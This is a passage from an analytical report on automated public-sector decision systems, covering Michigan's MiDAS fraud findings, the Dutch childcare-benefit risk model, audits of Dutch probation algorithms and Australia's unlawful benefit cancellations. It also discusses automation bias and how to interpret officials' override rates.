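The agency therefore ended up reversing 85% of the decisions the computer made alone, compared with 93% in the first review. If the 40,195 cases include all 22,427 from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the others. The first batch was unusually bad, and the famous 93% was never an error rate for the whole system. Across both groups in the final review, the agency reversed about 70% of findings, or some 44,000, which is still terrible for a process that could take someone's tax refund.

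A reversal meant that the agency could no longer support the accusation of fraud, but the person might still owe money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The overpayment in Michigan was therefore often real, even though the accusation and the penalty were wrong. In Robodebt, averaging could produce the whole debt.

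Averaging wages caused many of the other errors. It accounted for 72% of the reversals in the interim review, because the Department of Labor no longer accepted average wages as evidence that someone had worked in a given week. The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had no proper evidence that they had.

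### Did staff involvement help?

The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator had also handled the case, but at 44% it was still far too high. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and those it referred may have had stronger evidence from the start. Some of the difference may also come from contact with the accused person. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-involved cases as ones in which staff had contacted the claimant.

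Michelle Davison's case helps explain why staff made less difference than one might expect. They used the same rules as the software, and under those rules a missing reply meant fraud. In her file, employees' names appear beside every step in the relevant period except one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address in Flint that she said she had probably left by then. She gave the agency her new address by phone in December 2014, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January the agency issued another fraud finding. She won on appeal in May 2017.

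The agency's division between computer and staff decisions is also less certain than it appears in the table. MiDAS logged each change in a case with an employee's name, or with the word "batch" if the system had made the change itself. In Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions. But the log had "batch" beside the final steps, which took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee had opened her cases, so both descriptions are partly right. The software companies argued in their defence that the claimants had no complaint about automated decisions because examiners had decided most of their cases. The judge replied that the agency's rules had determined the result either way.

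### The auditors and the appeals

Well before the 93% figure appeared, there were signs that most fraud findings would not be upheld on review. In August 2015 the agency withdrew about 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge and had its own staff review them. By September they had reviewed 7,328 and upheld 8%, according to *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015), a report by the local television station FOX 17.

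The state's Auditor General found the same rate in the hearings that did take place. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the February 2016 audit, judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that came before them. They reversed, dismissed or changed the other 92%, or sent them back to the agency. Sending a case back is not an acquittal, so the figure doesn't prove that 92% of the people were innocent. Judges upheld only 21% of the agency's other decisions, so fraud was the worst part of a wider problem. The queue for a hearing peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

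A second audit that April found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The poor explanations probably affected how many people appealed. In the final review, the agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that people had already resolved through appeals and 62,784 that nobody had appealed. It reversed 70% of the unappealed cases. A low appeal rate, about 7% here, is therefore poor evidence that a system's decisions are right.

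### Ten years to a settlement

Grant Bauserman did appeal in time. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested online, but the hearing office returned the case to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. By then he had filed a class action. The Michigan Supreme Court recounts the case in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

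The state argued for years that it could not be sued in this way. An appeals court dismissed the claims as too late in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court revived them in 2019, ruling that the six-month limit ran from the day the agency took a person's money, not from the day it accused them. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allows damages, but thought this case did not meet it.

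Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The 2019 ruling had allowed the case to continue but made the class smaller. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could join. The system had been deciding fraud cases for about 17 months before that date. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, and about 3,200 people share the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). That averages about $6,250 each before legal fees. The $20 million came on top of refunds, which the agency had put in 2017 at more than $20.8 million.

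The number of victims is less clear. *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), a report by the radio station Michigan Public, cites the agency as saying that computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people. But in May 2017 the agency had used the same number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. The final review raised that total to 49,910 people and counted reversals by case, not by person. Since about 30% of the findings stood, the number of people falsely accused must be somewhat below 49,910.

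Cahoo and the other federal claimants did worse, losing their suit against two agency supervisors in June 2023. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, Sutton (2023) held for a federal appeals court that the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law, but the court did not rule that the system was fair. American law generally holds officials personally liable only for breaking rules that were already clear, and such a violation can be hard to prove when the automated process is of a new kind. The 2017 settlement of an earlier federal case achieved more, committing the agency to suspend collections and review its findings. Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies a computer identified.

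### How the Dutch model chose families

The Dutch childcare benefit helps parents pay for nurseries and childminders, and most of its administration was already automated. Each month the benefits system calculated a draft decision for every application. From April 2013 to November 2019, the risk classification model (*risicoclassificatiemodel*) processed these drafts before any money was paid. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, describes how the model used them.

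The agency's staff had built the model from thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It identified features more common among the incorrect ones, gave each a weight and combined them into a score between 0 and 1. The features included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

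Each month the agency investigated the highest-scoring applications, as many as its staff could handle, rather than every application above a fixed score. A family's chance of selection therefore depended partly on who else had applied and how many officials were free. The model selected almost 93,000 applications in all, or more than 1,100 a month. About 67,000 concerned rent and 26,000 childcare.

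### How nationality entered the score

One feature was "Dutch citizenship, yes or no", and a "no" raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as "yes", so dual nationality did not in itself raise the score. The ministry says the feature was included because a fraud involving Bulgarians was in the news when staff designed the model, and because officials believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the feature in 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

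The feature stayed in use for childcare benefit until October 2018 and for rent benefit until April 2019. The agency dropped it because it had almost stopped predicting errors, not because anyone had ruled it unlawful. A check of predictive value will not remove a discriminatory feature that still helps predict errors.

Removing it did not remove nationality from the model altogether, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number. Immigrants get this number when they register in the Netherlands, so an adult with a recent number has usually arrived recently. An analysis in April 2022 found that this feature also had a discriminatory effect, according to the benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024). The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

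Households with incomes below €20,000 a year were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare. The ministry points out that low earners receive the largest benefits, so an agency trying to prevent large repayments would check them more often even with an unbiased model. The ministry accepts that this explains only part of the pattern and that bias cannot be ruled out.

The model may also have reinforced its own mistakes. The agency fed the results of its checks back into the model as new examples, including checks on applications the model had selected. If an official wrongly cut a benefit because a document had gone missing, the case could become an example of an incorrect application, and similar families would then score higher. The agency also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this effect, but random selection would not correct for papers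 lost by the same officials.

### What followed for a selected family

The official who received the file saw neither the score nor the reason for selection. This usefully prevented the official from deferring to the score, but it also meant that nobody could tell the family why they were under investigation. An official who found nothing wrong could not know which suspicion they had ruled out.

New applicants waited for their first payment while the check lasted, sometimes for months, and the ministry admits this could put them in financial trouble. Families already on benefits kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for. If an official saw a possible error, they asked the family for documents. A family that did not send them, or whose documents the agency lost or misfiled, could have its benefit cut even if it had made no mistake. Officials reduced or stopped benefits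 in 60% to 70% of the selected applications.

Dienst Toeslagen drew samples of these cases to find out whether officials had treated them more harshly than others. Officials had written to ask for information in 448 of 600 sampled childcare cases, and in 221 of those the family had not replied or had replied incompletely. Only 71 of the 221 got a reminder. The study treats a missing reminder as harmful because the official went straight on to cut or stop the benefit. As in Michigan, people could be harmed by failing to reply, but in the Netherlands an official acted on the missing reply.

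A comparison group of families, whom the agency had selected for their large benefits, fared worse on this measure, with only 14 of the 197 who sent missing or incomplete replies getting a reminder. Officials also phoned people somewhat more often in cases the model had selected. The study found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them, and no sign in the files that nationality had affected how officials handled a case.

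The study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Agency staff did the coding, although two outside professors reviewed the method and results. The second comparison group, for rent benefit, was unsuitable. The study also compared one group labelled high-risk with another, without judging whether any of the decisions were correct. Its finding is compatible with equally harsh treatment of everyone who came under scrutiny, which fits the rest of the evidence. If so, the model mattered because it influenced who faced that treatment.

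The worst part was the size of the repayments. As the agency applied childcare law, parents could lose their entire benefit over a small fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,500, a proportionate rule might have cost them a few hundred euros, but the agency could demand the full €10,000. The ministry acknowledged in its letter that strict application of the law often produced large repayments from small errors, although the model was partly meant to prevent large repayments by catching errors early.

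### The harm that did not start with the model

The model was one of several ways parents were drawn into the scandal. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a summary of its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), argues that racial profiling was part of the system's design and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused as a result. The first claim is largely right about the effect, because the model used citizenship as a feature, but the second puts too much of the blame on the model.

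Most victims seem to have been harmed through something other than the model's selection. Dienst Toeslagen counted more than 80,000 people whose applications the model had selected. By January 2024, about 5,500 of them were also recognised victims under the government's compensation scheme. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 victims, the model had selected at most about a quarter of them. Even that share may overstate the model's role, because some of the 5,500 may have been harmed by another investigation, and some were selected only for rent benefit. The comparison is rough, and the number of recognised victims has probably changed since then.

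Group investigations were one such route. The agency suspected certain childminding agencies and nurseries of organising fraud and investigated the parents who used them, so a parent with an ordinary risk score could still lose their whole benefit. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, describes two complaints that reached the data protection authority. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that officials kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of those parents were of foreign origin.

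The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV), of people it suspected of fraud. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a 2022 Politico article, reports that people on the list could not find out why they were there or defend themselves. An audit found that officials had paid particular attention to people with "a non-Western appearance". Being on the list also raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit, so an unproven suspicion could affect the model's output.

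It is hard to say how much discrimination each of these routes caused. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports on an analysis by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights of all childcare benefit applications in 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to face some form of scrutiny. That figure covers several kinds of checks, including those in which officials themselves chose the families.

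### What the inquiries and the regulator found

The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation in July 2020. It found three violations of privacy law in the benefits agency's use of nationality. Two of them were also discriminatory, including the use of citizenship in the model. The authority considered that feature unnecessary because the agency could have assessed risk in less intrusive ways. The agency shut the model down for good that month. It had stopped using the model in November 2019, but only because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints.

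The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 over nationality data and €3.7 million in April 2022 over the blacklist. The fines were for separate failures, and correcting the model alone would have left the blacklist in place. Fixing both would still have left a law under which small faults led to ruinous debts.

Parliament's first inquiry into the affair reported in December 2020. It found institutional bias, and it found that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. The government resigned over the affair the next month. The second inquiry, which covered anti-fraud policy more broadly, reported in February 2024 under the title *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, this inquiry criticised the model's technical quality, its lack of statistically relevant indicators and the absence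 of any correction for bias. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that officials had mistakenly used the model as though it found fraud, when it was supposed to find applications with errors.

Michigan also treated possible errors as fraud, and did so more directly than the Netherlands. MiDAS detected mismatches that might be errors, and its rules declared them fraud if the person did not explain them. The Dutch model estimated the probability of error, and people then treated the families as suspects.

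### What a count of automated decisions would record

| | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Flagged a mismatch, decided on fraud, set the penalty and started collection | Ranked applications by risk of error |
| Who made the final decision | Software in most cases, staff in the others | An official |
| Type of rules | Written by the agency | Learned from past cases |
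| Main cause of wrong outcomes | Silence treated as intent, and averaged wages | Discriminatory selection, lost or missing papers, and a harsh law |
| Cases | 62,784 without an appeal, of which software alone decided 40,195 | Almost 93,000 selected applications |
| Fully automated decisions among them | 40,195 | None |

A national count like Sweden's would have included 40,195 of Michigan's decisions but missed the other 22,589, even though the software also started those cases and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in them.

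The Dutch model would not appear in such a count because, as Dienst Toeslagen points out, it made no decisions on anyone's entitlement. An application that passed every check could go from draft decision to payment with no official involved, and would count as fully automated. When the model picked a family for investigation, an official made the decision, so that decision would not be counted as fully automated. The statistics would therefore mislead, since the agency would have appeared less automated as the model exposed more people to scrutiny.

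## What have auditors found when they examined systems in use?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits model were closely examined only after they had done widespread harm. Auditors sometimes examine a system earlier, while an agency still relies on it and believes it works. They have read program code, rerun formulas and compared software with the law it applies. The faults they find are often basic. In one Dutch tool, two formulas were swapped for seven years before anyone noticed.

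### Nine algorithms, one checklist

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published conditions for the responsible use of algorithms. They cover responsibility, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Court applied them to nine algorithms that public bodies were using. It included simple algorithms because they can affect citizens as much as complex ones.

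Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The faults in the other six included weak control over how an algorithm performed, a risk of bias, and gaps that could let data leak or let unauthorised people in. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crime was likely. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

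An agency fails this kind of test if it cannot show that it controls a risk, whether or not the algorithm has harmed anyone. An algorithm can meet every condition and still get individual cases wrong. The Court chose systems that mattered to citizens, so its result does not show that two thirds of the government's algorithms are faulty. Even if it had picked the nine at random, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

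The Court continues to audit algorithms, covering three in each annual audit of the ministries, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to audit the 120 AI systems that central bodies reported using in 2024.

The audits of 2025, published in 2026, found familiar problems. In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, the Court called on customs to improve the algorithm it uses for export checks. It also examined iTrechter, a police system that applies profiles to data such as number-plate camera records. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), a set of answers to parliament, gives the main results:

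- The police had never carried out a data protection assessment of iTrechter.
- They could justify the characteristics used in the profiles, which lowers the risk of direct discrimination, but had done nothing about indirect discrimination.
- All the profiles examined had a clear purpose, but for about half of them the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.
- Some of the software was so old that the police could not always demonstrate that it was secure.

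The Court judged the privacy risk partly under control because a public prosecutor reviews the reasons for each profile. Four years after the first audit, the police were again using a system without checking it for a form of bias.

### Swapped formulas in the probation service

Three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. In each case, staff must fill in OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford University that estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years. It uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use. Each answer has a weight, and a formula turns the weights into a percentage. For reoffending in general, 30% to 50% counts as medium risk and anything higher as high risk.

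The justice inspectorate investigated the service's algorithms between January and October 2025. For Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), it read OxRec's code, version history and design documents and compared them with the published formula. It found three programming errors, all of which dated from the tool's introduction in 2018:

1. The formulas for detainees and non-detainees had changed places. This made detainees seem less likely to reoffend and everyone else more likely.
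2. The software treated people detained for less than six months as non-detainees.
3. The weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users scored too low for general reoffending.

The first two errors cancelled each other out for people with short detentions. The software put them in the wrong group, and the swap then gave them the right formula. Correcting only the swap would have made their scores wrong.

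The service had also removed two characteristics without recalculating the other weights. One was serious mental illness, which the software treated everyone as not having, so people with psychosis, for example, scored too low. The other was migration background, which the service left out because using it would have breached the constitution's ban on discrimination. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had a migration background. That average may work for a large group, but it doesn't fit any individual.

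Those prisoners were a poor match for the people the Dutch service assesses. The data came from 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch caseload includes suspects who have not been convicted. The Swedish and Dutch definitions differed for 11 of the 13 characteristics. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. Before the launch, researchers had tested OxRec on Dutch data and lowered everyone's score, but they kept the Swedish weights.

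### What the 21% means

The inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of answers and compared the scores the software gave with those a correct application would have given.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Every percentage OxRec produced was at least slightly wrong, but most errors were too small to change the risk category. For general reoffending, the category changed in about 21% of the simulated cases, usually because the tool had underestimated the risk. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds this up to about a quarter.

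Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If the simulation resembled the real caseload, about 9,000 people a year would have received the wrong category. But the inspectorate did not recalculate actual files, and some combinations of answers are surely much more common than others. Part of the 21% may also come from leaving out migration background, which the service had good reason to do.

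Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". This is misleading because the inspectorate measured how far the Dutch software departed from the intended formula, not how often it misjudged who would reoffend. Even the intended formula predicts reoffending only modestly well. In the Dutch test, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 75% for the Swedish tool.

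Nobody knows how many sentences or releases the errors affected. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec result, but it did not examine how the scores influenced advice or judgments. The service's director told Dutch television that she could not rule out that some people had wrongly been released early or given longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The service has since stopped using the tools.

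The inspectorate found no programming errors in three other tools, which staff use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, but it was concerned that nobody had tested two of them on Dutch offenders. It was also concerned that the same category can mean different risks on different tools. A "high" risk starts at 19.6% on one of the three, but at 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. Staff using the sexual-offence tools could easily misread the category because they see it and the points for each answer, but not the percentage chance of reoffending.

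Correct code would not have settled whether OxRec discriminated, either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool had no question about ethnicity, and did not measure the score's effect. The inspectorate concluded that the neighbourhood score and income were both likely to disadvantage people with a migration background, and that the service had not met the strict conditions for using them.

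OxRec also illustrates why lists of government AI are unreliable. The service did not consider the tool AI because it does not keep learning, but the inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system under EU law. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses the case to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. During the investigation, none of the four risk tools was in the Algorithm Register.

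### When "must" became "may"

In the Australian case, the software did what its designers intended, and became unlawful because Parliament changed the law.

Australians who receive unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since 2018 the government has penalised those who repeatedly fail to do so under the Targeted Compliance Framework. Private companies under government contract, called employment services providers, record most of the failures. Someone with enough recorded failures enters a "penalty zone", where the next failure costs one week's benefit and the one after that costs two weeks' benefit. After a third, the government cancels the benefit, and the person must reapply and go without payment for four weeks.

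Before each of these penalties, an official at Services Australia considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the benefit to be cancelled if there was no excuse for the third failure. When the official recorded that failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This was lawful because the official had nothing left to decide.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that payments were cancelled contrary to law after an amendment on 8 April 2022. The amendment changed the rule that officials "must" cancel a payment to "may". An official who found no reasonable excuse for a failure now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Officials did not consider this, and the software still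 cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded the failure.

An official had looked at every one of these cases, so a count like Sweden's would probably not class them as fully automated, even though the official decided only about the excuse and software determined the penalty.

### How two agencies missed one word

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, had asked for the amendment. It wanted the law to better reflect existing practice and told Services Australia that no processes would change. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendments were therefore "never designed to support automation of decisions".

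When Services Australia saw the draft in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Routine checks couldn't catch the mistake. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules were now wrong. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a legal basis, but its staff wrongly believed that the automatic cancellations had one. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter, and DEWR stopped the cancellations in July 2024.

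The number of people affected appears in several versions:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 964 | People whose benefits the system unlawfully cancelled under this rule between April 2022 and July 2024 |
| 985 | The cancellations those people received |
| 1,009 | Probably the 964 plus 45 people whose benefits the system cancelled after the pause, under a different rule |
| 9,642 | A copying error: 964 followed by the number of footnote 2 |

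The right figure for the "must" and "may" problem is therefore 964 people, which is not a total for the whole framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) notes concerns about the other rule, which covers people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The report cites a Guardian article that puts the number of people with illegal cancellations above 300,000.

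First Nations people made up 46% of the 964 people but only 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefits if an official had used the discretion properly. The Ombudsman considered this unfair, because every cancellation was unlawful and people had to find old records to correct the agencies' mistake. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68% of the total. So by DEWR's own assessment, using the discretion properly would have changed the outcome in about two thirds of cases. This estimate is rough, because reviewers worked from incomplete files up to three years later.

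The framework also had ordinary software errors. Two kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long, and the repair introduced another that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised to put human decision-makers into the process and to remove automation where the law requires it. Cancellations remained on hold.

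### Benefit models in Britain and France

Fraud models are harder to audit from outside, because agencies fear that publishing the details would help people cheat. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to pick out suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department's internal analysis from February 2024 found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, but the department had blacked out which groups were affected. It had not tested for bias by race or sex. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, because an official always makes the final decision.

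In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for versions of the risk score that the national family benefits fund had used between 2010 and 2018. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score. The code shows how the formula treated poor families, but the group did not get the results. Measuring unfair selection would also require knowing how many of the high-scoring households had made mistakes. The British department had that kind of information about its own model but withheld the most useful part.

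### Why the same faults keep coming back

Many of these faults lasted because nobody was responsible for the whole system. At the Dutch probation service, knowledge about the algorithms was split among three organisations, and no person or committee was in charge of maintaining them. In Australia, one agency wrote the policy, another ran the payments, and private companies recorded the failures. Each could reasonably believe that someone else was checking whether the parts still worked together.

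Agencies also rarely compared a system's output with what happened afterwards. The probation service had collected OxRec answers since 2018 and could have used them, together with later convictions, to test the tool and recalculate its weights, but it never did. Swedish agencies had stopped sampling some of their automated decisions. Regular checks of outcomes might well have revealed that OxRec was underestimating detainees' risk of reoffending, even if nobody had read the code.

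It would not have caught the Australian problem, though, because an unlawful cancellation looked exactly like a lawful one in the data. Someone had to compare the amended law with the software's rules. Agencies therefore need both checks, and they need to repeat the legal one whenever the law changes, even if they think nothing important has changed.

Good records of earlier software versions help auditors establish how far back a fault goes. The probation service had such records, so the inspectorate could date the errors to the launch in 2018. Without them, the inspectorate could have shown that the current software was wrong but not for how long, and the service would have had no firm basis for deciding which old cases to review.

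### Would officials have done better?

An audit can prove that a particular system has a fault, but it is much weaker evidence about government systems in general, because auditors look where they expect trouble. For example, the Dutch inspectorate listed seven algorithms at the probation service, examined the four that seemed riskiest and found programming errors in one. Neither one in four nor one in seven is a useful estimate of how often algorithms at other agencies have such errors.

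Most audits also don't measure how often officials would get the same cases wrong. This comparison matters most to an agency deciding whether to keep a system, because switching off a faulty tool could make decisions worse if officials would make more mistakes. The Swedish audit of income decisions is a partial exception, since it compared decisions by both software and staff with employers' payroll data. The Dutch and Australian auditors made no such comparison.

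The Australian figures suggest that human decisions are not a reliable benchmark. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the penalty zone. After talking to the job seekers, its officials overturned 27% of them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. In a separate three-month period, they found that 51% of the job seekers they assessed could not meet the requirements providers had set.

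Those rates can't be compared directly with the software's error rate. Many reversals followed from new information, such as a medical condition the provider had not known about, so the provider may have acted reasonably on what it knew. The software's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. All 985 cancellations were unlawful, but DEWR thought about a third of the people affected would have lost their benefits anyway.

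The two kinds of error can also combine. When a provider recorded a failure against someone in the penalty zone, the system suspended the person's payment before any official had looked into it. Officials later overturned 27% of cases. In those cases, a person had made the questionable decision and software had put it into effect immediately. Comparing people with software would miss this harm because both contributed to it.

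A fair comparison of staff and software needs the same cases, a reliable way to tell which was right, and a human judgement made before seeing the software's answer. The probation service was close to having all three. Staff gathered the facts about each person, and later convictions would show who had reoffended. But the software displayed OxRec's result just before asking for the official's final view, so the service had no record of what staff would have concluded alone. Training material described staff's own judgement as about as reliable as tossing a coin. The service could have tested that claim by asking staff for their estimate one screen earlier, then checking both predictions two years later. It would have had to allow for people who were in prison during that time and had little chance to reoffend.

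## When an official signs off, who has decided?

Most of the systems that governments report leave a person formally in charge. Britain's benefits department cited this when it defended its fraud model. But in Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had also handled. A signature is evidence that a person took part in a decision, but it doesn't show how much that person decided, and agencies rarely collect the data that would.

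### How readily do people follow software?

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a recommendation too readily, even when other information contradicts it. An official with this habit passes on the software's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in aviation, medical diagnosis and other work. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for the result. Selective adherence is the habit of following a recommendation when it fits one's own view and ignoring it when it doesn't. An official who does this can act on a prejudice and cite the software as the reason.

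In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both habits in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. They found no automation bias, as people overrode the algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. They did find selective adherence, as people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

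The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They also overrode advice that other evidence contradicted, but showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal, so the absence of selective adherence could equally be typical of civil servants in general.

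Interviews suggest the same thing. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence, though, because officials who defer to a tool may not notice or may not want to admit it.

Other experiments have found substantial automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain the conflicting results. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine instead paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

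*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public switched their answers after getting advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The public switched more often in every version of the experiment, possibly because of the cadets' training, though the experiment did not test this. Among the public, neither the source of the advice nor the adviser's confidence made a significant difference. Together with the stereotype result, this suggests that some of what people call automation bias is a willingness to take advice from anyone.

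The laboratory results are mildly reassuring about officials, but participants had more time for their one invented case than a caseworker with a full queue would have. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Offices can easily add such effort, as Michigan's consultants would have done by requiring a manager's approval for each disagreement with the software.

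### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of recommendations that the responsible official changes. It is easy to collect because the software already stores both its recommendation and the final decision. But a rate of 2% doesn't show whether officials sign whatever appears on the screen or examine every file and agree with the software 98% of the time.

To separate the two, an agency has to find out what officials would have decided without the recommendation. The test works like this:

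1. The software produces an answer for every case.
2. The agency picks some of the cases at random and hides the answer from the official.
3. Officials decide all the cases.
4. The agency counts how often their decisions differ from the software's answer, first where they could see it and then where they could not.

Because the hidden answers are chosen at random, the two groups of cases should otherwise be alike. If officials disagree with the algorithm more often when its answer is hidden, the difference measures how much the recommendation influences them. This invented example compares two offices, with both groups scaled to 10,000 cases.

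| Per 10,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials depart from the software's answer when it is hidden | 1,200 | 250 |
| Officials depart from it when it is shown | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Decisions moved by showing it | about 1,000 | about 50 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%. In office B, officials nearly always reach the software's answer by themselves. In office A, officials working alone would have disagreed with the software 1,200 times, but they drop 1,000 of those disagreements after seeing its answer. The software has in effect decided about a tenth of office A's cases, though an official signed every one.

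The figure of 1,000 is a net one, because some officials may react against advice and reject an answer they would have reached alone. Office A can have at most 200 such cases, since its officials departed from the answer only 200 times when it was shown. If each case has only two possible outcomes, showing the answer therefore changes between 1,000 and 1,400 decisions.

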